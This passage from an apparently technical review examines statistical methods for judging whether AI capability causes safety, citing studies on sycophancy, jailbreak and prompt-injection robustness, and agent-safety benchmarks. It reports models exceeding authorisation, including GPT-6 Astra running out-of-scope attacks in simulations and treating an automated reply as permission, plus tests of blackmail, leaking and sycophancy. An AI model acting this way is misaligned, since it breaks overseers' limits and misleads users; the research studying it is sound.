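The two cases can produce exactly the same correlations. Suppose that all three variables are standardised, that capability and preference data have a correlation of 0.6, and that

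$$S = 0.2C + 0.5P + \text{noise}$$

where $S$ is safety, $C$ is capability and $P$ is preference data. The correlation between capability and safety is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 in both cases. A researcher who compares only models with the same amount of preference data will also get 0.2 in both cases.

If preference data is a confounder, 0.2 is the causal effect of capability, and the other 0.3 is misleading. If it is a mediator, the causal effect is 0.5, because a more capable model would lead the developer to collect more preference data, which would make the model safer. In that case, adjusting for preference data would remove more than half of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

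The right figure also depends on the decision. For a regulator deciding whether to drop a requirement for safety training, 0.2 is more useful even if preference data is a mediator, because it estimates the effect of capability when the amount of preference data doesn't change.

This ambiguity does not arise when the mediator is something the model itself learns, such as a better understanding of the rule behind its safety examples. Adjusting for that would hide a real benefit of capability.

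Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study shows how one variable can be both a confounder and a mediator. The title says that training on the test task "confounds" evaluation, but an appendix treats it as a mediator between a model's release period and its accuracy. They estimate that being newer raises MMLU accuracy by 7.1 points through test-task training and changes it by −0.4 points (not significant) in all other ways. The 7.1 points should be included when asking whether newer training practices raised MMLU scores, but removed when asking whether newer models know more. For the correlation between capability and safety, removing the effect of test-task training would usually be right, because practising for tests can raise both scores without changing what either is meant to measure.

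Knowing when developers made their decisions can help tell a confounder from a mediator. If a developer fixed its preference-data budget before pretraining began, the budget can't be a response to how capable the model turned out to be. Measuring capability on the base model also helps, because post-training comes later and can't affect that score. A rich developer may still have spent more on both stages, though. A developer might also set an initial budget and then increase it for a promising model. Preference data would then be partly a confounder and partly a mediator, and in the example above the causal effect would lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

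## What statistical adjustment can and cannot repair

Researchers who can't control how developers train their models can still try to adjust statistically for the influence of training. This works if they have an accurate measure of the relevant training, which outsiders rarely have.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how strongly two things go together when we hold a third fixed. To compute one for capability and safety with training held fixed, a researcher first fits a line that predicts each model's capability from its training. A model's residual is its actual capability minus its predicted capability. The researcher finds the residuals for safety in the same way, then correlates the two sets. A positive result means that models more capable than predicted from their training also tend to be safer than predicted.

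The same answer comes directly from the three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{CS \cdot T} = \frac{r_{CS} - r_{CT}\,r_{ST}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CT}^2)(1 - r_{ST}^2)}}$$

where C is capability, S is safety and T is shared training. The subtraction takes away the correlation that training would produce on its own.

In World C, the imaginary case where capability lowers safety by 0.2 but shared training hides the harm, capability and safety correlate at 0.6. Training correlates with capability at 0.8 and with safety at 0.84. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.84) = −0.072, and the partial correlation is −0.22. Dividing −0.072 by $1 - r_{CT}^2$, which is 0.36, gives −0.2, the regression coefficient for capability with training held fixed. This equals the causal effect.

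In World B, where capability has no effect, the same calculation gives zero. With a good measure of training, we could therefore distinguish worlds that look identical on a plot of capability against safety. The result is causal only if training is the sole confounder and is not also a step by which capability affects safety.

### When the measure of training is noisy

Nobody publishes a figure for "shared training", so a researcher would have to use a proxy, such as release date or the size of the developer's staff. A proxy's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects what it is supposed to measure; the rest is random error.

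Suppose the proxy for training in World C has a reliability of 0.5. Random error multiplies its correlations by √0.5, or about 0.71, so it correlates with capability at 0.57 instead of 0.8, and with safety at 0.59 instead of 0.84. The estimated effect of capability is then

$$\frac{0.6 - (0.57 \times 0.59)}{1 - 0.57^2} \approx +0.39$$

The true effect of capability on safety is −0.2. Adjusting for training lowered the estimate from 0.6 but left it positive, so a researcher could wrongly report that capability makes models safer "even after controlling for training".

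For any reliability λ, the estimate is

$$b + g\,\frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda r^2}$$

where b is the true effect of capability, g is the effect of training and r is the correlation between capability and training. In World C this gives:

| Reliability of the proxy | Estimated effect of capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | +0.39 |
| 0.8 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.20 |

The estimate turns negative only when the proxy's reliability exceeds about 0.89. Averaging several proxies raises reliability if their errors are independent, but it would take nine proxies, each with a reliability of 0.5, to pass that threshold.

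A researcher who knows the reliability can correct for it by dividing each of the proxy's correlations by √λ before using the formula. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the reliability. If the researcher believed it was 0.6 when it was really 0.5, the corrected estimate would be +0.09, which still has the wrong sign. Giving every model the same further training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for exam practice, avoids the need to measure the earlier training.

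### Comparing one developer's models

Another way to avoid measuring training is to compare models from the same developer. Imagine two developers with three models each. The first developer's models have capability ranks of 1, 2 and 3 and safety ranks of 3, 2 and 1. The second developer's models have capability ranks of 4, 5 and 6 and safety ranks of 6, 5 and 4. Across all six models, the rank correlation is +0.54, but within each developer it is −1. The positive correlation comes entirely from the second developer's models being both more capable and safer.

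For model i from developer j, we can write

$$S_{ij} = bC_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $u_j$ is everything about the developer that affects all of its models equally. Subtracting the developer's average from both sides gives

$$S_{ij} - \bar{S}_j = b(C_{ij} - \bar{C}_j) + (e_{ij} - \bar{e}_j)$$

The term $u_j$ has dropped out, so lasting differences in money or safety culture can no longer distort the estimate, even if nobody measured them.

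Anything that differs between a developer's own models can still distort a comparison within developers. A developer's later models are usually more capable, but they also usually have better data and more safety work behind them. If half of the variance in World C's shared training lies between developers and half lies between models from the same developer, the comparison gives +0.39. The proxy with a reliability of 0.5 gives the same wrong answer, because each adjustment removes only half of the variance in training and the other half still inflates the estimate.

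### How many models are there really?

Standard formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence, but many models on public leaderboards are not. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which were fine-tuned versions, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. The paper calls this "pseudo-replication" and warns that it makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the model families with the most members.

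For families of equal size m, a common approximation for the effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,k_C\,k_S}$$

Here $k_C$ measures how alike models in the same family are in capability, from 0 for no more alike than models from different families to 1 for identical. $k_S$ does the same for the part of safety that capability doesn't predict. If $k_C$ is 0.8 and $k_S$ is 0.5, a panel of 40 models in families of four gives about as much information as 18 independent models. A correlation would then have to reach about 0.47 to pass the usual significance test, instead of the 0.31 needed with 40 independent models.

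Researchers can also resample whole families. They draw families at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as they started with, then recompute the correlation. They do this many times, and the spread of the results shows how much the correlation depends on which families were in the panel. This makes the stated uncertainty more realistic, but it doesn't reduce the bias from a confounder that affects every family.

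### An audit of four agent-safety tests

The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses partial correlation, comparisons within organisations and resampling of whole organisations. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine organisations.

In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in what it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to analyse. The capability score is the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, which the researchers measured in the same way for every model.

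They also collected three outcomes outside the four benchmarks: success at simulated retail customer-service tasks, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and resistance to 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak templates. They later added newer models for the two safety outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original panel | Correlation with capability, expanded panel |
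|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Jailbreak resistance | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation between capability and safety scores was −0.44 in the original panel, which suggests that more capable models were better at the job and more willing to blackmail or leak. But the 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so the correlation could be due to chance. It was weaker in the expanded panel, but that change could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07.

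Wang and colleagues tested whether the mix of organisations explained why the original correlation was so much lower. They drew sets of 21 models from the expanded panel with the same mix as the original, and the typical correlation was −0.17, so the mix doesn't explain the difference. Newer models may behave differently, but the data don't establish that.

The comparisons within organisations vary even more:

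| Organisation | Models | Avoiding blackmail or leaking | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

If safety and capability were unrelated, four models would still rank in exactly the reverse order on the two measures by chance once in 24 tries, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's models also scored close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The averages summarize such different figures poorly and don't reliably estimate capability's effect on safety within any one company.

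### What the scoring rule and the panel changed

The choice of metric changed some of the audit's correlations more than an adjustment could be expected to. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU is +0.71 using balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, and +0.16 using specificity, the share of safe records it labels correctly. Specificity's correlation with MMLU had been +0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested.

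R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a more basic fault. It gives no direct credit for recognising safe records, so a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Adjusting F1 for capability wouldn't fix this, because the scoring rule would still reward labelling everything "unsafe".

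The choice of models affected the correlation as much as the choice of metric. With seven models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, which made it look as if models that recognised safe behaviour well were more willing to do harm. With 18 models it was +0.02, but leaving out one organisation at a time moved it between −0.22 and +0.39.

The partial correlations in the audit control for capability but not for training. They test whether a safety benchmark helps predict an outcome once MMLU and GPQA scores are known. The clearest result was a partial correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance across 19 models, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when the researchers resampled whole organisations. Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the agreement is reassuring about AgentHarm but is little evidence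 about safety in general. The correlation also doesn't estimate the effect of capability on safety.

None of the benchmarks predicted task success after the researchers adjusted for capability. But the panels were so small that the study had only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, so it could easily have missed moderate relationships.

Adjusting for capability could not fix the problem of missing data. On InjecAgent, the share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100% and tended to be higher for more capable models. Llama 3.1 8B gave 116 usable answers out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Counting its unusable answers as successful attacks lowers its score to 12.3%, and counting them as safe raises it to 73.7%.

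Wang and colleagues list several other limits. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning on fixed questions, not planning or tool use, so the adjustment may not fully account for capability. They ran each model only once per benchmark. The blackmail and leaking scenarios are fictional, and scores on the two kinds of scenario agreed only moderately. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. They also planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and no outside record shows when they wrote their predictions, so they treat the study as exploratory and make no causal claim.

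### Treating the base model as the confounder

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) try to draw causal conclusions from leaderboard data. They start with more than 1,500 models fine-tuned from a much smaller number of base models. A strong base model tends to raise every score of every model built on it, so the researchers treat the base model as a common confounder and analyse the models built on each one separately.

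For each base model, the method applies independent component analysis to the fine-tuned models' scores on six benchmarks. This technique splits mixed signals into separate sources, much as software can separate voices that several microphones recorded together. Here the sources are three independent ways in which the fine-tuned models differ.

They then look for three underlying capabilities, each of which is the same combination of benchmark scores for every base model. The capabilities must form a sequence in which each one depends on its own source and can also depend on the capabilities before it. They try every way of matching up the sources across base models and keep the one that fits best. Using several base models helps because fewer causal orders can explain the data from all of them than from just one.

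In the resulting sequence, general problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. The conclusion depends on strong assumptions:

- The relationships are linear, and no capability affects itself through a loop.
- The sources are independent and not normally distributed.
- Each benchmark reflects the same mixture of capabilities whatever the base model.

Jin and colleagues measure how far the data depart from independent sources, on a scale where 0 means fully independent. The largest departure is 0.04 for a set of four base models, but they got that figure after leaving out a fifth model, Qwen2-7B, which fit less well. Choosing the base models partly by fit makes the good fit less convincing, and the researchers limit their causal conclusions to the four they kept.

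A small experiment offers better evidence for one of the links, from instruction following to mathematics. After the researchers fine-tuned models on instruction-following examples, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B. This supports the link only for the Qwen models. In a blog post of the same title (2025), the researchers add that when they included two more base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The link between those two therefore depends on which base models are in the data.

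The study does not measure any safety outcome. All six benchmarks test capability. Instruction following is the closest to a safety property, but a model that follows instructions well might also follow harmful ones.

Even with refusal or honesty scores added, the method would be poorly suited to testing whether capability makes models safer. Jin and colleagues find that pretraining compute largely determines general problem-solving, and models built on the same base share all their pretraining. Holding the base fixed would therefore remove most of the capability differences people have in mind when they ask about bigger models. The remaining differences come from fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning data could change both capability and safety.

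### How strong would a confounder have to be?

When nobody has measured a confounder, researchers can instead calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. The partial correlation formula gives a simple version. The adjusted correlation is zero when

$$r_{CT} \times r_{ST} = r_{CS}$$

To explain away a correlation of 0.6, a confounder's correlations with capability and with safety must multiply to 0.6. If the two are equal, each must be about 0.77. Neither can be below 0.6, because the other would then have to exceed 1.

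*The Price of Intelligence* found a correlation of 0.880 between release date and capability, which helps in judging whether such a confounder is plausible. The comparison is rough because that paper studied different models. The last column of the table shows how strongly a confounder that correlated with capability at 0.880 would also have to correlate with safety.

| Observed correlation | Size | Needed with each, if equal | Needed with safety, if 0.88 with capability |
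|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance, 41 models | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Worlds A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, 26 chat models | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The jailbreak correlation looks fragile. Developers' safety work has grown over the years, and if that growth had a correlation of 0.39 with jailbreak resistance, it would explain the result. A single confounder could explain the TruthfulQA result only if it correlated almost perfectly with both the TruthfulQA and capability scores. Several smaller confounders might explain it together.

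Sensitivity analysis of this kind considers only confounders. Measurement overlap, which also affects TruthfulQA, and the selection of models need separate checks.

### Why compute is a poor instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes capability, has nothing to do with the confounders, and affects safety only by changing capability. If Z is such a variable and $S = bC + gT + e$, then

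$$\text{Cov}(Z,S) = b\,\text{Cov}(Z,C) + g\,\text{Cov}(Z,T) + \text{Cov}(Z,e)$$

The last two terms are zero for a valid instrument, so dividing Cov(Z,S) by Cov(Z,C) gives b. The researcher doesn't need to measure T or even know what it is.

Suppose hardware faults ended some training runs early, at random. The affected models would be less capable for a reason unrelated to their developers' money or care, so a researcher could compare their safety with that of the other models. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because the affected models would also have been trained on less text, including text about dangerous subjects and about how people ought to behave. That could change their safety in ways that don't depend on capability.

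Training compute is a poor instrument for capability, even though it predicts capability well. It isn't independent of the confounders, since developers who can afford the most compute often have better data and do more safety work. More compute can also affect safety directly, for instance by letting a model memorise more hazardous details from its training text.

Using compute as an instrument could even make the estimate worse. Suppose that in World C compute correlates at 0.9 with capability and 0.8 with shared training, and affects safety only through those two. The instrumental estimate is then −0.2 + (1.0 × 0.8)/0.9, or about +0.69, which is further from the true effect of −0.2 than the unadjusted estimate of 0.6.

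If an instrument barely affects capability, even a small chance correlation with shared training can change the estimate substantially. For example, if the instrument's correlation with capability is only 0.1, and its correlation with shared training in a small panel is 0.05 by chance, World C's estimate moves by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, from −0.2 to +0.3. Random faults are rare, so they would probably be a weak instrument of this kind. The best instrument would be one that a developer deliberately randomized, but that would make the study an experiment.

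### Two successive models

A model and its immediate successor share a developer and differ by only months, so comparing them removes more differences than comparing a developer's whole range. The change in safety between them is

$$\Delta S = b\,\Delta C + g\,\Delta T + \Delta e$$

where Δ means the newer model's value minus the older one's. To work out b from this equation, a researcher needs to know that training didn't change in any way that matters for safety, or how much the changes mattered.

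In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hostile actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2% of the time. The rate rose with each newer model, which might suggest that capability is making the models less safe.

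Capability certainly changed between the two models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a difficult hacking test that GPT-6 Astra passed in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may therefore reflect attacks that the older model would have carried out if it had been able to. Counting attempted and completed attacks separately would help show how much.

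The models' behavior changed too. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Help Net Security reports that the two older models never asked. This difference could easily come from a change in post-training, which would belong to the ΔT term.

The direction of the change also depends on the test, since GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of whether models do only what they are authorised to do.

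AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so its figures describe the model without part of its usual protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions for the release of GPT-6 Astra. AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. More runs would make the 29.2% and 6.3% figures more precise, but wouldn't separate the effect of capability from the effects of everything else OpenAI changed.

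## Experiments that change size or computing time and keep the training fixed

An experimenter can avoid unknown changes in training by keeping the training the same. One method is to train several models that differ only in size, on the same data in the same order, and measure the safety of each. Another is to let one finished model reason for longer before it answers.

Models trained this way share a developer, a date and a recipe, so none of these can explain a difference in safety. But a larger model might also be safer for reasons other than capability, for example because it memorised more of the refusals in its training data. Let N be size on a logarithmic scale, and suppose that each unit of N raises capability by k. If

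$$S = bC + hN + \text{noise}$$

then one more unit of size changes safety by bk + h, where b is the effect of capability and h is the effect of size by every other route. With k = 0.8, a measured effect of 0.3 could mean that b is 0.375 and h is zero. It could also mean that b is −0.2, as in World C, and h is 0.46. (The h term is also one reason why compute is a poor instrument.)

A developer deciding whether to build a bigger model with the same recipe needs only the total, and the experiment gives it.

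### Sycophancy in larger models

Ethan Perez and colleagues published an early study of this kind, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which they used language models to write the test questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models in that study more often repeated the user's preferred answer.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used three of Perez and colleagues' tests on PaLM, a family of Google models. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% from there to 540 billion. Fine-tuning on instructions also increased it at every size.

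The tests asked for opinions on subjects such as politics that have no correct answer, so knowing more facts doesn't help a model score well. But a model has to work out which answer the user would like before it can give that answer. A small model that can't do this will seem uninfluenced by the user's views, which could explain part of the increase with size.

According to Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues also tracked sycophancy as models received more reinforcement learning from human feedback. A more recent study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), varied the amount of preference training directly. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on larger random samples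 of the same data produced more sycophancy. Matching the model trained on the full dataset took at least 75,000 examples, so discarding over 70% of the data would make no difference. The amount of preference training can therefore change sycophancy even when model size stays the same.

Models that handle images give conflicting results. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small open models score pictures of fantasy characters, and found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size. According to the paper, larger models' scores were better grounded in what the pictures showed, so the test may partly measure how well a model interprets images. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews scaling results and cites a preprint that found the opposite within the Qwen2.5-VL family, where visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 95.3% in the 72-billion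 version.

### Resistance to attack, with and without defensive training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the ideal design. Most of its results come from Pythia, a suite of ten open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their architecture and training are consistent, and all of them were trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens.

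Howe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a simple task, such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. They then ran automated attacks on the models and measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong under attack. The safety score therefore excludes mistakes the models made before the attack.

Without defensive training, larger models were harder to attack on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and below 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference. Results were also mixed for Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

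Defensive training had a more reliable effect. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal examples. After five rounds, or 5,000 training examples, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. On film reviews, a similar fall had required a model about 1,500 times larger. With more rounds, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size.

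Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but more total computing time, because each round took longer. They were also more robust when the attack changed slightly, though no model was robust when it changed a lot. At every size tested, an attacker who doubled their computing time gained more than a defender who doubled theirs, but the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew.

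Canale reanalysed the Pythia data to estimate how much computing time a developer would need to bring attack success below 10%. The time needed grew with model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. If each training example takes ten times as much computing time on the larger model, the developer would need only about 40% as many examples.

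In a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, Canale applied the same method to other safety properties. The exponent for correcting false answers was −0.05, so a model ten times larger would need about 0.9 times the computing time. The exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions (about 3 times the computing time) and 0.89 for sycophancy (about 8 times), though Canale treats the sycophancy result as inconclusive. He used one training method for each property and tests with only two possible answers, and the exponents for false answers and dispositions rose towards 1 among the larger models, so extrapolating these figures to the largest models in use would be risky.

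Howe and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks more often in a test of refusals, at every step up in size. The models had already had safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it, so this result, like the earlier ones, concerns size and safety training together. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests, while the largest refused at least 98.1%. The researchers scored each model only on requests it had originally refused, so the smallest model probably faced an easier set, and it still did worse.

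Comparisons within other model families give conflicting results on the effect of size. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and concluded that a minimum size seems necessary for complex safety behaviour, but that post-training matters most. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent trend with size, and in most open families the larger models were more vulnerable to attacks. These comparisons are less controlled than those within Pythia, because developers rarely publish enough to show that every size had the same training. Howe and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen2.5's training data are not public.

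*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) avoided this problem by training its own models, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Among models that received safety training only after pretraining, the larger ones were much better at classifying unsafe content. Models that were also trained on comments about safety throughout pretraining did better at every size, so they had less to gain from being larger. The benefit of size therefore depended on how the models were trained, which is the effect modification described earlier.

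### The same model with more time to reason

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers tested whether extra reasoning makes a model harder to attack (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). They varied the amount of reasoning they asked for from the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave neither model extra training against the attacks. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so differences in training cannot explain the results.

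On tasks with clear rules, attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In one task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero.

The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content policies. The attackers didn't know how much reasoning the model was using, and the researchers randomised the order of the five levels. They then took 20 successful prompts from each level and tried them at the other four. The middle column below is calculated from the average number of attempts per success.

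| Reasoning level | Success rate of new attempts | Success rate of prompts from other levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 (most) | 4% | 19% |

The last column probably exaggerates the benefit. Level 1 was tested on all the prompts that had beaten level 5, which were presumably among the strongest, but level 5 was tested on none of them. The success rate of new attempts, which don't have this problem, also fell by about half from the lowest level to the highest.

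Extra reasoning didn't help everywhere. An automated attacker that could keep rewording harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to ambiguity, since many of the reworded requests no longer clearly broke the model's policies even though the grader counted the answers as harmful.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefited from more reasoning. But when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, more of it consistently made the models less robust. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that reasoning made models more vulnerable when nobody was attacking them but less vulnerable to some strong attacks. Giving a model more time to think could therefore make it safer in one product and less safe in another.

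These experiments still don't isolate general capability. Extra reasoning makes o1 better at many tasks, but it also gives the model more opportunity to apply its safety training. In an example from Zaremba and colleagues, the reasoning begins by stating that the answer must comply with OpenAI's policies. A model without that training might use the time differently. The researchers say that a model must already have learned its safety rules, and that extra reasoning helps it apply them to unfamiliar cases. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this view. It found that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern.

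### Long reasoning that nobody asked for

Zaremba and colleagues also compared cases where a model reasoned for unusually long with typical cases at the same setting. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases. Asking the same model for more reasoning made attacks less successful, so the correlation within these settings had the opposite sign to the causal effect. A likely explanation is that some attacks confuse the model, which makes it both reason for longer and fail to resist them.

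Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar reversal when they studied how models fail. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that gives a different wrong answer each time has high variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. They compare high bias to consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and high variance to an industrial accident.

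For each science question, the researchers divided a model's attempts into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. But when the researchers increased the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The question's difficulty can't explain why longer attempts were more incoherent, because the researchers compared attempts at the same question, but something may have gone wrong in particular attempts that made the reasoning both longer and less consistent.

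The researchers tested the effect of size by giving MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise with size without larger models making more random errors. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.06 for each. The large model has less variance and much less total error (0.12 vs. 0.40), but its incoherence is 50% instead of 25%. Incoherence helps predict what kind of failure to expect, but it is a poor safety metric by itself. Most of these results also come from exam questions and coding tasks, where an error is usually a failure of capability.

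### One model at many points in its training

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Comparing a model's checkpoints varies the amount of training while keeping size and developer fixed. If capability drives a safety property, it should usually change gradually as the model becomes more capable during pretraining.

Huang and Cai measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints from 30 open training histories. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict presented as the model's own earlier answer. A user then disagreed without offering an argument. The score is how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark.

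OLMo-3 7B's sycophancy score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when examples of instructions entered the training data. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at the first checkpoint and showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints. Apertus v1 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with fine-tuning. None of the three shows the steady change expected if sycophancy simply followed capability. The timing in OLMo-3 suggests that the new data caused the jump, but Huang and Cai say that several things changed together during training and that they haven't isolated a cause.

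Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 checkpoints in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and seem to disagree with Huang and Cai about when the behaviour starts. They found that base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained model did. However, Yao and colleagues tested whether a model gave up its own correct answer, whereas Huang and Cai supplied the first answer and counted any change, including from wrong to right. Both studies found that base models already tend to follow an opinion stated in the prompt.

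Refusals also changed a great deal while size stayed the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the instruction-following version, supervised fine-tuning on example answers reduced this rate to 3.0%, preference training raised it, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9%. The reasoning version finished at 7.6%. The paper doesn't attribute the gap between the two versions to reasoning, because their training data and objectives also differed.

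### Comparing the signs with those from mixed panels

The table compares these experiments with Ren and colleagues' correlations for chat models. The entries on truthfulness and size come from Canale's review.

| Property | Correlation across chat models | Larger model, similar recipe | More reasoning, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% | Worse in PaLM | Not tested in these studies |
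| Resisting attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% | Inconsistent without safety training, better with it in Qwen2.5 | Usually better when the rules are clear |
| Truthfulness | 81.2% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Worse in early pretrained models, better with a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers | Not tested in these studies |

Zaremba and colleagues contrast their result with the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found between jailbreak resistance and pretraining compute. They suggest that extra reasoning improves robustness in a way that extra pretraining doesn't. They may be right, but the contrast is weaker than it looks, because none of the jailbreak correlations with compute was statistically significant for chat models. Howe and colleagues also found that size had no reliable effect without safety training. Since developers differ in how much safety training they do, we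 would expect a weak correlation across models from different developers.

The correlations for base models were much more negative, probably because of differences in competence. Howe and colleagues' scoring removes much of this effect, which may be why they didn't find a similar decline with size.

Whether larger models are more or less truthful seems to depend on which models researchers compare and how they prompt them. A large early model may have learned popular misconceptions from its training text that a small one never picked up. Later training, or even a suitable prompt, could lead a larger model to use its better knowledge instead. The trend would then reverse even though size still affected a model's knowledge in the same way.

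The panel and the PaLM experiment agree on sycophancy, which is some evidence that the panel's correlation isn't due only to differences between developers. The evidence would be stronger if larger models were more sycophantic under many training recipes. Huang and Cai's results give reason to doubt that they are, because a change of data in OLMo-3 had a large effect on sycophancy in a short time, with no change in size.

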